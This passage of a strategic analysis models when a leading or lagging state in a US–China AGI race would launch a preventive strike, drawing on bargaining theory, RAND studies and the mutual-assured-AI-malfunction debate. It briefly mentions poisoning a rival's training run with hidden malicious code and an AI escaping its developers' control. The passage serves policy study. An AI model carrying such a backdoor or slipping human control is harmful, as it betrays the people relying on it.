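In the three-stage model, a laggard that foresees a large shift attacks before the leader can use its lead. By contrast, Burdette and Demelash rank attempts to preserve an AGI monopoly as a greater danger than attempts to prevent one, though they think war is unlikely. They reached the same conclusion in the later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

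### Which leaders would take the risk

Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 430* that Burdette and Demelash weigh four things: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well a preventive strategy would work, what losses it would bring, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. The first three correspond to parts of the bargaining model: the size of the shift and its erosion, what an attacker can lock in, and the destruction d.

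The fourth changes the leader's rule. A leader strikes at its peak if the erosion ε exceeds k, but that assumes it can keep the peace once the laggard has caught up. Suppose it thinks that a war will break out then anyway, with probability h. Extending the three-stage comparison, the leader strikes if

ε > (1 − h)k

If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, k is 0.25. A leader that sees a 60% chance of a later war would then attack to avoid an erosion of just over 0.10. A leader would attack to avoid any erosion if it were certain of a later war, or if it expected the laggard, after catching up, to demand everything saved by avoiding war. Burdette and Demelash count such excessive demands as part of the fourth variable.

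They consider war unlikely partly because a government would attack only if it believed that AGI will shift power decisively and irrevocably, that this will leave it at the mercy of enemies bent on its destruction, and that it can prevent this by force without setting off a general war. Leaders who believed all this "might roll the iron dice". If each belief had a 30% chance of being held, independently of the others, a government would hold all three less than 3% of the time. In practice the beliefs are probably correlated, since a government that fears its rival is also more likely to fear the rival's AI.

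*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants recommended how the American government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. People make recommendations more freely in an exercise than in office, but the result suggests that beliefs about the technology could influence both what officials decide and how long they take to decide.

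One part of the RAND study seems to fit the laggard better than the leader. Burdette and Demelash put the odds of an attack highest when leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and, especially, rapid change and durable advantages for the first mover. In the model, a leader with a durable advantage has no reason to fear waiting. But a monopoly might be durable only if the leader defends it. If striking its one close rival could extend a one-year lead to decades, the leader would have reason to strike both to keep its lead from eroding and to make a lasting gain.

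### Why the laggard may miss its chance

Before anyone has AGI, the laggard has to act on a forecast. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, an abstract of a paper on preventive action against rival AI programmes, says that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to act especially strong, but could also discourage political leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or near the danger is. Once the leader has AGI, its government is much less uncertain, because it can see what the system does. It can then ask how long the rival will need to build one.

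The exception that best reconciles the RAND finding with the model is therefore a laggard that does not see the shift coming in time.

A laggard may also see the shift but be unable to stop it. Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also finds it hard to imagine either side having intelligence on the other's progress that is reliable enough to justify a war. Both points also apply to the leader, but its new AI might give it better cyberweapons and intelligence, and a laggard with fewer data centres has fewer targets to hit.

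Whether the leader is the likelier attacker depends on how likely the laggard is to attack early. Suppose a large shift is coming and each side attacks whenever it has both the motive and the means. If all leads created by such shifts will erode by more than k, the leader is the likelier attacker when the laggard has less than an even chance of both foreseeing the shift and being able to stop it. If only half of those leads will erode that much, the laggard's chance must be below one in three. The RAND ranking is therefore compatible with the model only on a fairly pessimistic view of laggards' ability to foresee and stop such shifts.

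Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, places the main danger earlier, in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions. She is concerned with miscalculation, while Burdette and Demelash compare preventive motives, so both accounts could be right. She also suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable because it would give states a shared understanding of the risks. This is harder to reconcile with the three-stage model, in which a laggard that understood exactly how far it was about to fall behind would be more likely to attack.

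### What a strike would have to buy

A leader's motive to strike also depends on how much its monopoly on AGI is worth in a war. According to Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the advantages of moving first are easy to overstate, because militaries adapt quickly during war and AGI would face many of the obstacles that already make decisive victory rare. If the leader's policymakers agree, they will expect to lose little when the monopoly ends.

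Suppose the leader does have something to lose, and considers sabotage that would delay the laggard without settling the dispute. Its share is 0.8 but is about to fall to 0.5 as the laggard catches up. As in the earlier example of a limited strike, the attack destroys 2% of the value and carries a 5% risk of escalating until everything is lost. With an annual discount factor of 0.95, the attack is worthwhile only if it delays the laggard by more than about two years and seven months. If the leader's current share is only 0.6, the delay has to exceed nine years.

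The laggard in the earlier example would attack to gain a delay of three weeks because it faced ruin, whereas this leader faces a return to equality. A leader therefore needs a strike that causes a longer delay or carries less risk of escalation. If that risk were 1% instead of 5%, a delay of about a year would be enough to justify an attack by a leader whose share is 0.8.

When the delay from a strike runs out, the leader faces the same choice again, so a leader that finds one strike worthwhile will tend to keep striking. Ten strikes that each carry a 5% risk of nuclear war together carry a risk of about 40%. The laggard would also learn from each attack, and it too could build the dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres that Burdette and Demelash recommend as protection against preventive attack.

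Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, groups the ways of averting such attacks into denial, punishment and reassurance. A laggard could hide its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or offer the leader transparency. Of the three, retaliation is the hardest to make credible against sabotage or a cyberattack, because the victim may not be able to prove who did it. This makes covert action the most tempting form of strike for a leader and also the least likely to appear in a study of the causes of war.

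### When deterring a rival costs more than fighting it

In the arguments so far, the leader attacks only because it expects to lose strength. Powell describes a second mechanism that requires no shift in power. Most bargaining models include what war destroys but leave out what states spend every year to prevent one. If a leader can deter its rival only by spending heavily forever, it may prefer to fight once and end that spending.

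In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that to deter the Soviet Union, the United States would have to be ready at any instant to inflict greater losses than it suffered. He expected this to work, but he thought that if the expense had to continue indefinitely, it would drive the country either to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to ask whether they owed it to future generations to start the war themselves at the best moment.

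Powell's version of the argument has two states that divide their resources between consumption and arms. Let m₁ and m₂ be the fractions of their combined resources that they spend on arms. Let g be the difference between the leader's chance of winning if it rearms and attacks and its chance if the laggard does so. At least one very patient state prefers war if

d < m₁ + m₂ + (1 − d)g

Suppose war would destroy a fifth of two states' combined resources and attacking brings no advantage (g = 0). If the states together spend 10% of their resources on arms, peace leaves them 90% to consume, while war leaves 80%. If deterrence requires 25%, peace leaves 75%, and no division of that can give both states what they expect from fighting. An advantage in attacking makes war attractive at lower levels of arms spending. With g at 0.1, the threshold falls to 12%.

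Concessions do not help here, because the two states would still have to guard whatever they agreed on. Both would gain by disarming together, but neither can trust the other to disarm.

For a leader in AI, the yearly cost of deterrence would include any data centres, chips and secrecy it would not otherwise want. Much AI spending also makes a country richer, and that part is not a cost in Powell's sense. A less visible burden is the danger of moving fast. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection as Mueller that competition is already leading companies to cut corners on safety and security. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that racing could end with humanity losing control of AI. If staying ahead carried a 1% risk each year of losing everything, a state with a discount factor of 0.95 would lose about 16% of the value of its future. War would then be the less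 damaging choice if it destroyed less than 16% of that value and victory ended the risk.

That proviso weakens the argument when it is applied to AI. In Powell's model, the winner takes over the loser's resources and spends nothing more on arms. A state leading in AI that defeated its main rival would still have to watch every other state able to build a comparable system, and to control its own system. Eisenhower also had a cheaper option than war. His administration lowered the cost of deterrence by cutting spending on conventional forces and relying more on nuclear weapons.

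### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest precedent for a monopoly on AGI is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. American officials had a large lead and knew it would end, and in the model the leader is the side that attacks under those conditions.

The best-known official calls for war came after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The air force suspended the head of its Air War College, General Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week if ordered to. President Truman rejected preventive war in a broadcast on 1 September.

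While it was the only country with nuclear weapons, the United States lacked the means to defeat the Soviet Union without heavy losses. It had 13 bombs in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a military committee led by General Hubert Harmon estimated that an atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet government surrender, and the Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.

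In the model, an American attack on the Soviet Union before it caught up would have destroyed a large share of what was at stake (a high d) and done little to make the American lead permanent. If the United States expected its chance of winning to fall from 0.8 to 0.5 once the Soviet Union caught up, it would have had reason to attack only if war destroyed less than about 23% of what was at stake. A war in which it lost Western Europe would have destroyed far more.

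The American lead also peaked after the monopoly ended. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union still had few bombers that could reach American cities. When Eisenhower wrote to Dulles, an attack was probably more likely to succeed than it had been under Truman. The first state to build AGI might likewise be strongest some time later, when it has enough chips to run many copies and its armed forces have learned to use them. That would give it a reason to wait, even though its rival was catching up.

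Neither Truman nor Eisenhower attacked, but we can't tell from one case which consideration stopped them. Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators, but a government can sincerely object to such a war and also have too few bombs to fight it.

The precedent of the 1940s suggests that an AI leader is unlikely to start an all-out war. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union then, even though the Soviet Union could not retaliate against American cities, as China can today. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, but accepts that fear of a decisive advantage might change this.

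The precedent is a poor guide to smaller strikes. A president in 1948 who wanted to end the Soviet nuclear programme had to plan for a world war, while one who wants to slow a Chinese AI programme could order a cyberattack that the public never hears about. An AI lead may also last months instead of years, which would give a leader less time to build the means for an attack but also give opponents inside the government less time to stop it.

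### What a leader can do instead

At the height of its lead, a leader can often get much of what it wants by asking. The laggard will reopen the settlement after catching up, though, so the leader has reason to ask for a concession that prevents this, such as the closure of large data centres. But such a concession weakens the laggard in the next round of bargaining. Powell compares such cases to Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967, where the disputed territory was itself a source of military power.

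In a model of Fearon's that Powell discusses, the stronger state makes one demand after another, each the most that the weaker state will accept rather than fight. This does not lead to war as long as small concessions only slightly change each side's odds of winning one. War can follow when a single concession changes those odds sharply.

Suppose the laggard has a 0.3 chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the benefits, and closing its data centres would cut that chance to 0.1. Fighting now is worth 0.24 to the laggard. If the leader would take the whole surplus from avoiding war, closing the data centres would leave the laggard with only 0.08, so it fights. If the laggard could keep that surplus, it would have 0.28, so it closes them. Powell shows more generally that a jump of any size can cause war between patient states when the state making the demands has all the bargaining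 power, but that the jump has to exceed k when the conceding state has it.

A leader that wants to avoid war should ask for a limit on new chips before it asks rivals to give up the chips they already have. Making these requests in stages takes time, and a leader six months ahead may not have enough.

The leader can slow the laggard's catch-up without its consent by denying it chips, and this can replace a strike even if the leader keeps only part of its lead. If the lead raised its chance of winning by 0.4 and k is 0.25, the leader loses its reason to attack once it can keep more than 0.15 of that 0.4. The policy has to start early because chips the laggard has already installed keep working. Export controls therefore do little against a rival that is a few months from success, and by then force may be the only way to delay it much.

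Denying a rival key resources can also provoke the attack it is meant to make unnecessary. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, and Japan went to war while it still had reserves. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Export controls might add to this danger, because if China cannot buy Taiwan's best chips, it loses less if a war destroys the factories.

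If the leader instead uses its AI to extend its lead, it no longer has a motive to attack, but it becomes more threatening to the laggard. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that racing to superintelligence carries a significant risk of great-power war unless the state's adversaries do not know how important superintelligence is, the project stays secret, or the adversaries believe they can still win. The first two conditions keep the laggard from seeing the shift in power. The third restrains the laggard but requires a close race, in which the leader can expect to lose its advantage and so could have a reason to strike.

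A leader can also try to lose less when its monopoly ends. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. In the model this reduces ε, because the leader's chance of winning falls less when the laggard catches up. The strategy also leaves the laggard's programme alone, so it is less likely than sabotage or chip denial to provoke the laggard into attacking, unless the laggard sees the new defences as preparation for an attack by the leader.

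## The laggard's case for striking before it falls behind

China trails the United States in AI, so most writers on early strikes ask whether China would attack an American project. Delaney divides the argument that it would into three premises and gives each a probability:

1. China will expect its government to fall, or its status as a great power to end, if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
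2. If so, China will take action that sets American AI development back by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Together, the premises imply about a 25% chance that Chinese threats or attacks will hold back American AI. The first two alone imply a 42% chance that China attacks with some success. The difference, about 17%, is the chance of the most dangerous outcome, in which China attacks and the United States does not back down. These estimates are one analyst's guesses, and the premises affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation.

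On this argument, China would attack because it could not trust American promises. Delaney notes that the United States has sometimes sought regime change in countries that challenged its core interests. But a state that could overthrow a rival might still decide not to, because it might lose trade, divert resources from its own growth, or lose cities to the rival's surviving warheads. Delaney reserves the term "overwhelming strategic advantage" for power so great that a state could use it with almost no loss to itself. A laggard that expects the leader to gain a smaller advantage than that has a little more reason to wait, though its survival would then depend on the leader judging that a confrontation is not worth the losses.

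The laggard may also fear that the leader will lose control of its own AI. Promises of good behaviour would not remove this fear, because the leader could lose control even if it meant to keep them. In the earlier example, where the leader's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the laggard had no reason to attack because it could keep up to 0.44 by waiting and expected 0.40 from fighting. A 10% chance that the leader's AI destroys everything lowers the value of waiting to just under 0.40. Fighting is then slightly better, if victory ends the danger and the laggard's own AI is no riskier.

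### A deterrent built on the motive to strike

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose to turn the laggard's motive into a deterrent, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If every state expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for sole control of superintelligence, no state has much reason to make one. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which a nuclear attack would have brought a devastating reply, but here the sabotage would come before the project succeeded. In a reply to critics in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja compare such sabotage to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

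Delaney lists the possible attacks from mildest to most severe. They begin with cyberattacks on training runs and with covert sabotage, such as paying local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables. Next come assassinations of leading researchers and missile strikes on data centres and the power grid. The most severe are nuclear attacks, including explosions high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across much of the United States. China would probably start with the mildest attacks, which would also show the leader how seriously it took the threat.

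In the bargaining model, the laggard's threat to strike is credible when a permanent shift in power exceeds the threshold k, because the laggard then does better by striking than by holding back. A leader that knows this gains nothing by starting a project that the laggard will certainly destroy.

Deterrence also requires that the leader lose more by trying than by holding back. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr point out that a state that halts its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival sabotages. If so, the leader might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because the leader would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous methods of development. They add that racing ahead anyway would confirm the leader's intentions and let other states justify stronger measures. Those measures could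 lead to a larger war.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds that nuclear deterrence kept the peace in the Cold War because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas the proposal relies on each side being ready to do so.

### Delay and the length of the lead

An attack on AI infrastructure is more likely to slow the leader than to stop it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney note that the leader could rebuild its data centres, move training elsewhere, spread it across many sites or put computers underground. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to bury. They also expect that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

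These claims are partly compatible. Mazarr's objection that there are hundreds of targets applies to an attack on a whole AI industry. A laggard that wants to interrupt one company's largest training run needs to hit fewer targets, at least until the company moves the work. An attack could also slow the leader even if it destroyed little, because protection takes time and money.

The six-month delay in Delaney's second premise makes a strike worthwhile only for a laggard that expects to lose a great deal. In the earlier example of a limited strike with a 5% risk of escalation, a laggard that now has half the benefits gains from a six-month delay only if it expects to keep less than about 13% of them once the leader's advantage arrives. A state that expects only to become a junior power would need a longer delay.

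The calculation assumes that the leader eventually gains the same advantage. But if the laggard is six months behind and keeps working while the leader rebuilds, a six-month delay could erase the lead. A strike could therefore prevent the shift in power without stopping the leader permanently. This matters most just before an intelligence explosion, when a lead of a few months could grow into a large gap in capability.

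The laggard gains less from an attack if its own progress depends on copying the leader. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, because they expect China to make better use of it. Such a "fast follower" would want to steal American research, and an attack that halted the research would leave it with less to steal. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal a model today if it wanted to. Theft also reduces the shift in power without destroying anything, though a state with too few chips might not be able to make full use of what it stole.

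China could also try to make the United States distrust its own models. Delaney suggests China might insert hidden malicious code into a training run, or just claim that it had. American commanders would then have to decide whether to use the model in a war without knowing if the claim was true. This could delay the American military advantage even while the data centres kept running.

If the leader retaliates only against the laggard's AI industry, the laggard may accept the exchange, because it has less AI to lose. Mueller compares this to giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen. The same reasoning makes Russia a more likely attacker than China in one respect. Delaney observes that Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI, whereas China has its own programme to protect and a chance of catching up.

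A laggard cannot wait indefinitely for evidence before attacking. Mazarr notes that a leader that reaches superintelligence first may be able to prevent the attack. The laggard therefore has to decide, while the leader's AI is still vulnerable, how much progress is too much.

### A threshold that is hard to see

AI development has no moment comparable to a nuclear missile launch, when the target knows that an attack has begun. Wildeford and Delaney expect the leader to advance in small steps, none of which looks serious enough to justify an attack. Diplomats call this salami slicing. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, argues that deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat to punish a state that crosses it. It finds that the current MAIM proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

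Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the red line at fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from research in which AI assists people. In practice, there is no sharp boundary between the two. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says the early stages of an intelligence explosion have arguably already begun, because so much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. A rival would have to judge whether the remaining human researchers were still directing the work or only approving the AI's decisions.

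Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies. Delaney similarly argues that nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but that Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nothing would happen.

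Both examples concern a state that has to avoid doing something obviously hostile, such as attacking a power grid or entering foreign airspace, but developing AI is a normal commercial activity. A company that wants to stay well clear of a vague threshold might have to give up products that its competitors are free to sell. The leader therefore has to give up more to stay clear of a vague threshold than the states in those examples do, which makes the leader more likely to test how far it can go.

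A vague red line weakens the deterrent but does not remove the laggard's motive to strike. The laggard can decide privately that the leader has gone too far, and the leader, not knowing where the limit is, may cross it by accident. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side examines the other's progress with near-paranoid intensity.

### Whether the leader gives way

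The American public has little interest in global dominance and would strongly prefer to avoid a nuclear war, so Delaney thinks the United States would probably negotiate. China could make negotiation easier by offering to slow its own AI development too. If it sabotaged American projects while speeding up its own, the United States would be much more likely to retaliate.

Wildeford and Delaney give reasons to expect less compliance. A president who negotiated under threat might look weak. The United States might also mistake a real warning for a bluff, and Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" with little consequence. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders who believed this might decide that an American lead was less dangerous than attacking.

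Norms also discourage an attack, since governments see AI training as legitimate and missile strikes on data centres as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials understand the danger, much as officials came to accept mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms could change faster if a war had already begun for another reason. Mueller points out that in a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or its forces. The laggard would then not have to start a war, which is the hardest part of a preventive attack.

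### Acting on a forecast

So far the laggard has known that a shift in power is coming. In reality it has to act on a forecast. Suppose it gives probability q to a permanent shift of size Δ and expects no shift otherwise. Extending Powell's comparison for patient states, waiting is worth at most 1 − (p + qΔ)(1 − d) on average, and fighting is worth (1 − p)(1 − d). The laggard therefore strikes only if

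qΔ > k

For two evenly matched states, with Δ at 0.4 and k at 0.25, q must exceed 0.625 for the laggard to attack. A laggard that puts the chance of the shift at 50% will wait, though it would attack if it were certain of the shift.

The required belief is lower if the laggard expects less from peace. The figure of 0.625 assumes that without a shift, the laggard could keep 0.60, the largest share the leader would concede without fighting. If the two would divide the benefits evenly, q needs to exceed only about 0.45. The required belief also falls when fighting destroys less. For the limited strike with a 5% risk of escalation, k was about 0.075, so a q of 0.19 would be enough if the strike could settle the dispute for good.

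A laggard that waits may learn whether the shift is really coming, but by then it may be too late to attack. Suppose it will learn the truth within a few months, and let w be the chance that it can still attack at the old odds when it does. It attacks at once only if

q[Δ − w(Δ − k)] > k

If w is 0.5, the laggard has reason to attack before it knows only if q exceeds about 0.77, instead of 0.625. If w is 1, it has no reason to attack before it knows, because it gives up nothing by waiting. If w is 0, it gains nothing from the information, so the threshold stays at 0.625.

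The value of w depends on how long an intelligence explosion would take. David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI analysis, argues that autonomous AI research could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. In the model, their longer timetable makes an early strike less likely, because the laggard can wait for proof. It also makes a later strike more likely if the proof arrives, because the laggard will still have time to act.

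For now, q seems to be low in Beijing. According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese officials' views agree that the officials do not expect a moment of severe strategic disadvantage. They see a gradual competition in which spreading and using AI matters as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If these Chinese views are wrong, China may discover the mistake only when its chance to attack has nearly gone.

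Mazarr thinks this calm is justified because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields. An AI that excelled at programming might not speed up biology much, and new discoveries would have to be tested and manufactured. If he is right, the laggard never faces one large shift in every field at once. But small steps can add up to a shift that exceeds k, as in the earlier example of a leader whose odds improved a little each year. So his argument is more reassuring if the laggard can catch up in some fields while falling behind in others.

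The calm could also end quickly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that preventive war is likely, partly because AI development looks harmless from outside. Visible proof of an intelligence explosion would change that impression and could raise q from 0.3 to 0.7 within weeks. A laggard that had stayed calm for years might then have reason to attack.

According to the paper, rivals may also misjudge who is stronger. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, and tests of it are often inaccurate. A state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent had already hacked its systems, so both sides could expect to win.

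### When the leader chooses the shift

In Powell's model, neither state chooses the shift in power, which could come from uneven economic growth, for example. In *Known Unknowns*, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014) observe that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments that a government chooses to make. They prove that if the rival can see the investment perfectly, peace prevails, because the threat of a preventive war deters the state from investing.

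In the running example, if the leader openly starts a programme that will raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9, the laggard attacks. The leader then gets 0.40 from the war and has also paid for the programme. It could have had at least 0.40 in peace, so it never starts the programme. The leader therefore avoids a shift that would be large enough to cause war in Powell's model.

If the leader can hide its programme, it may try to secure its advantage before its rival can respond. The rival knows this and may attack without proof that the programme exists, so some wars are mistaken. Debs and Monteiro illustrate the argument with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which followed ambiguous evidence of weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

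A simplified game, with invented numbers, shows how much visibility matters. Suppose the programme costs the leader 0.08, and the laggard can keep 0.60 if there is no programme. If the laggard never attacked without proof, the leader would often build in secret. If the leader always built, the laggard would always attack, and building would be a waste. In equilibrium, each therefore has to keep the other guessing:

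| Chance of detecting a programme | Chance of war | Share of wars fought over a programme that does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 38% |
| 50% | 69% | 17% |
| 70% | 66% | 4% |
| Above 75% | 0% | None |

As spying improves, it prevents most of the mistaken wars long before it prevents the others. War becomes much less likely only when detection is good enough to deter the leader from building at all. In this example, that takes a high detection rate because a leader that is struck loses only what it spent on the programme, which is the weakness that Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr found in mutual assured AI malfunction. If peace would otherwise give the leader half the benefits, it also loses 0.10 in a war, and a detection rate of 44% is enough to deter it.

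Debs and Monteiro also found that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely a state is to launch one against a rival that is not arming. Making war less destructive has a similar effect in the simplified game. If war destroys a tenth of the benefits instead of a fifth, the laggard will attack at a q of only 0.28, and 72% of its attacks without proof are mistaken. Sabotage that destroys little could therefore be the kind of attack that most often hits a harmless project.

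### What a rival can see of an AI programme

A large data centre is easy to see from space, but its owner can use it to serve customers, train a new model or run thousands of AI researchers. Suppose the laggard thinks there is a 30% chance that the leader has a secret programme of automated research. It then sees the leader build a huge data centre. The programme would certainly need one, but there is a 60% chance that the leader would have built it without the programme, so the laggard's estimate rises only to 42%. Next, a spy reports that AI systems are running the research. If the laggard would receive such a report 80% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false, its estimate rises to 85%. That is high enough for the laggard to attack, even though there is still a 15% chance that the programme does not exist.

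The threat of attack can therefore deter a state from building data centres more easily than it can prevent a breakthrough in algorithms. But a rival that tried to deter the leader from building any large data centre would also be demanding that it give up ordinary business. Deterrence also works only if the leader's government controls the investment. Kreps points out that commercial developers now lead much of the most advanced work, on timelines that can differ from their governments'. If Washington could not restrain its companies, the shift in power would be closer to the kind in Powell's model, which no threat can prevent.

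Kreps compares the ambiguous years before AGI to the period from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In the faster, more open race she favours, rivals could follow each other's progress through published tests and the size and energy use of computing facilities. Debs and Monteiro's result supports the case for openness if rivals can see a programme early enough for the leader to abandon it. If they learn of it only when an intelligence explosion is under way, the information may prompt them to attack.

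Openness may be hard to sustain even if both sides would benefit. Kreps acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that hides its own, and that China might value secrecy as a temporary advantage. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, worry less about uncertainty because they expect doubts about how large a lead is, and how long it will last, to discourage drastic action. In the model, doubt has this effect when it keeps q below the threshold, but the opposite effect when it lets the leader build in secret.

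Mueller's point that beliefs matter more than reality applies to q. If Fearon is right that AI cannot defeat a nuclear deterrent, the true shift may be too small to justify a war, but a government that believes AI can defeat a deterrent could still start one. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that chose a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in AI might feel similarly. He also notes that leaders tend to avoid wars they know to be very risky, so an unpredictable technology won't necessarily make them more aggressive.

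A leader can lower the laggard's estimate by not exaggerating what AGI would do for its armed forces, and Mueller advises the United States to avoid such claims. But AI companies have more influence than the government over what people expect of AGI, and they attract investment by promising that it will change everything.

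## Which bargains could still hold

In the running example, the two states are evenly matched today, the leader's chance of winning will rise to 0.9, and war destroys a fifth of the stake. The laggard can get 0.40 by fighting now. The leader will be able to get 0.72 by fighting later, so it will accept no less. Together the two claims come to 1.12, which exceeds the whole stake by 0.12. For patient states in general, the excess is Δ(1 − d) − d, which is positive whenever the shift Δ exceeds the threshold k.

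A bargain could shrink the shift in power, raise the cost of war, enlarge the stake, or bind the leader to leave its rival more than it has to. The table extends Powell's condition to show how large each change would have to be to close the gap alone.

| What changes | Without a bargain | Needed for peace |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's chance of winning after the shift | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Fraction of the stake that war destroys | 0.20 | 0.29 |
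| Size of the stake, if an early war would forfeit the growth | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| Share the laggard can count on after the shift | 0.28 | 0.40 |

The figure for war's destructiveness applies if war becomes more destructive both before and after the shift. If only a war after the shift became more destructive, it would have to destroy a third of the stake, which would protect the laggard and let it keep 0.40. If only a war before the shift became more destructive, it would have to destroy 44% of the stake, which would protect the leader and leave the laggard with 0.28.

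### Sharing the gains from AI

Advanced AI could make both countries much richer. If an early war would forfeit those gains, for instance by wrecking chip factories that take decades to replace, the laggard must choose between war, worth 0.40 of today's stake, and peace, worth 0.28 of a larger one. Peace becomes possible once the stake grows by 43%, because 0.28 of 1.43 is 0.40. The leader would then get slightly more than the entire original stake.

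The growth needed depends on what share of the gains would be lost in a war. If the winner of an early war could still collect half of them, the stake would have to grow by 150%. If 30% or less would be lost, no amount of growth would be enough, because the prize for winning an early war would grow too.

Growth also helps less as the leader's advantage increases. If the leader were certain to win and war destroyed only 2% of the stake, it could insist on a share of 0.98, and the stake would have to grow twentyfold to leave the laggard with 0.40. As the leader's victory becomes certain and the destruction from war falls to nothing, the laggard's share approaches zero, and no amount of growth is enough. Growth also offers little to a government that expects to lose power before it can benefit.

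Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that the United States and China could make peace more attractive through joint AI development and technology exchange between their firms. He expects rewards to work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behaviour, since either side can abandon a deal or cut off trade. A dominant leader, however, would lose little if the laggard stopped trading with it. Mueller thinks offering rewards suits American relations with other countries better than relations with China for now.

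### Agreements on pace

A leading state can often avoid war by asking for concessions in small steps, as with the limits on chips discussed earlier. This result comes from *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996), in which the stronger state takes only what its rival will yield without a fight, and war follows only if a step causes a large, sudden shift in power.

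AI progress lacks this brake if companies keep improving their models whatever the two governments want, so an agreement on pace would have to supply it. Otherwise, small steps can add up to a shift worth fighting over, as they did for the leader whose odds improved by 0.04 a year. By the earlier test for gradual shifts, war remains certain unless the agreement spreads the rise from 0.5 to 0.9 over at least four years if governments discount the future by 5% a year, or nineteen years if they discount it by 1%. The agreement would also need to slow progress most at points where a small technical advance could shift power sharply, such as the start of fully automated AI research.

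Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, used game theory to show that a state need not do better by racing while its rival holds back, contrary to the usual objection to a pause. In their model, each of two states either pauses or races towards superintelligence with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Their choice depends mainly on how bad they think losing control of superintelligence would be, compared with the value of winning safely.

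A simplified calculation shows how their argument works. Suppose two equal states each have an even chance of winning safely if both pause, and the winner takes everything. A state that races alone is sure to win unless there is a catastrophe, which has a 15% chance of happening. If a safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −C, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Pausing is better if C is above about 2.3. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of nothing, C would only have to exceed about 1.3.

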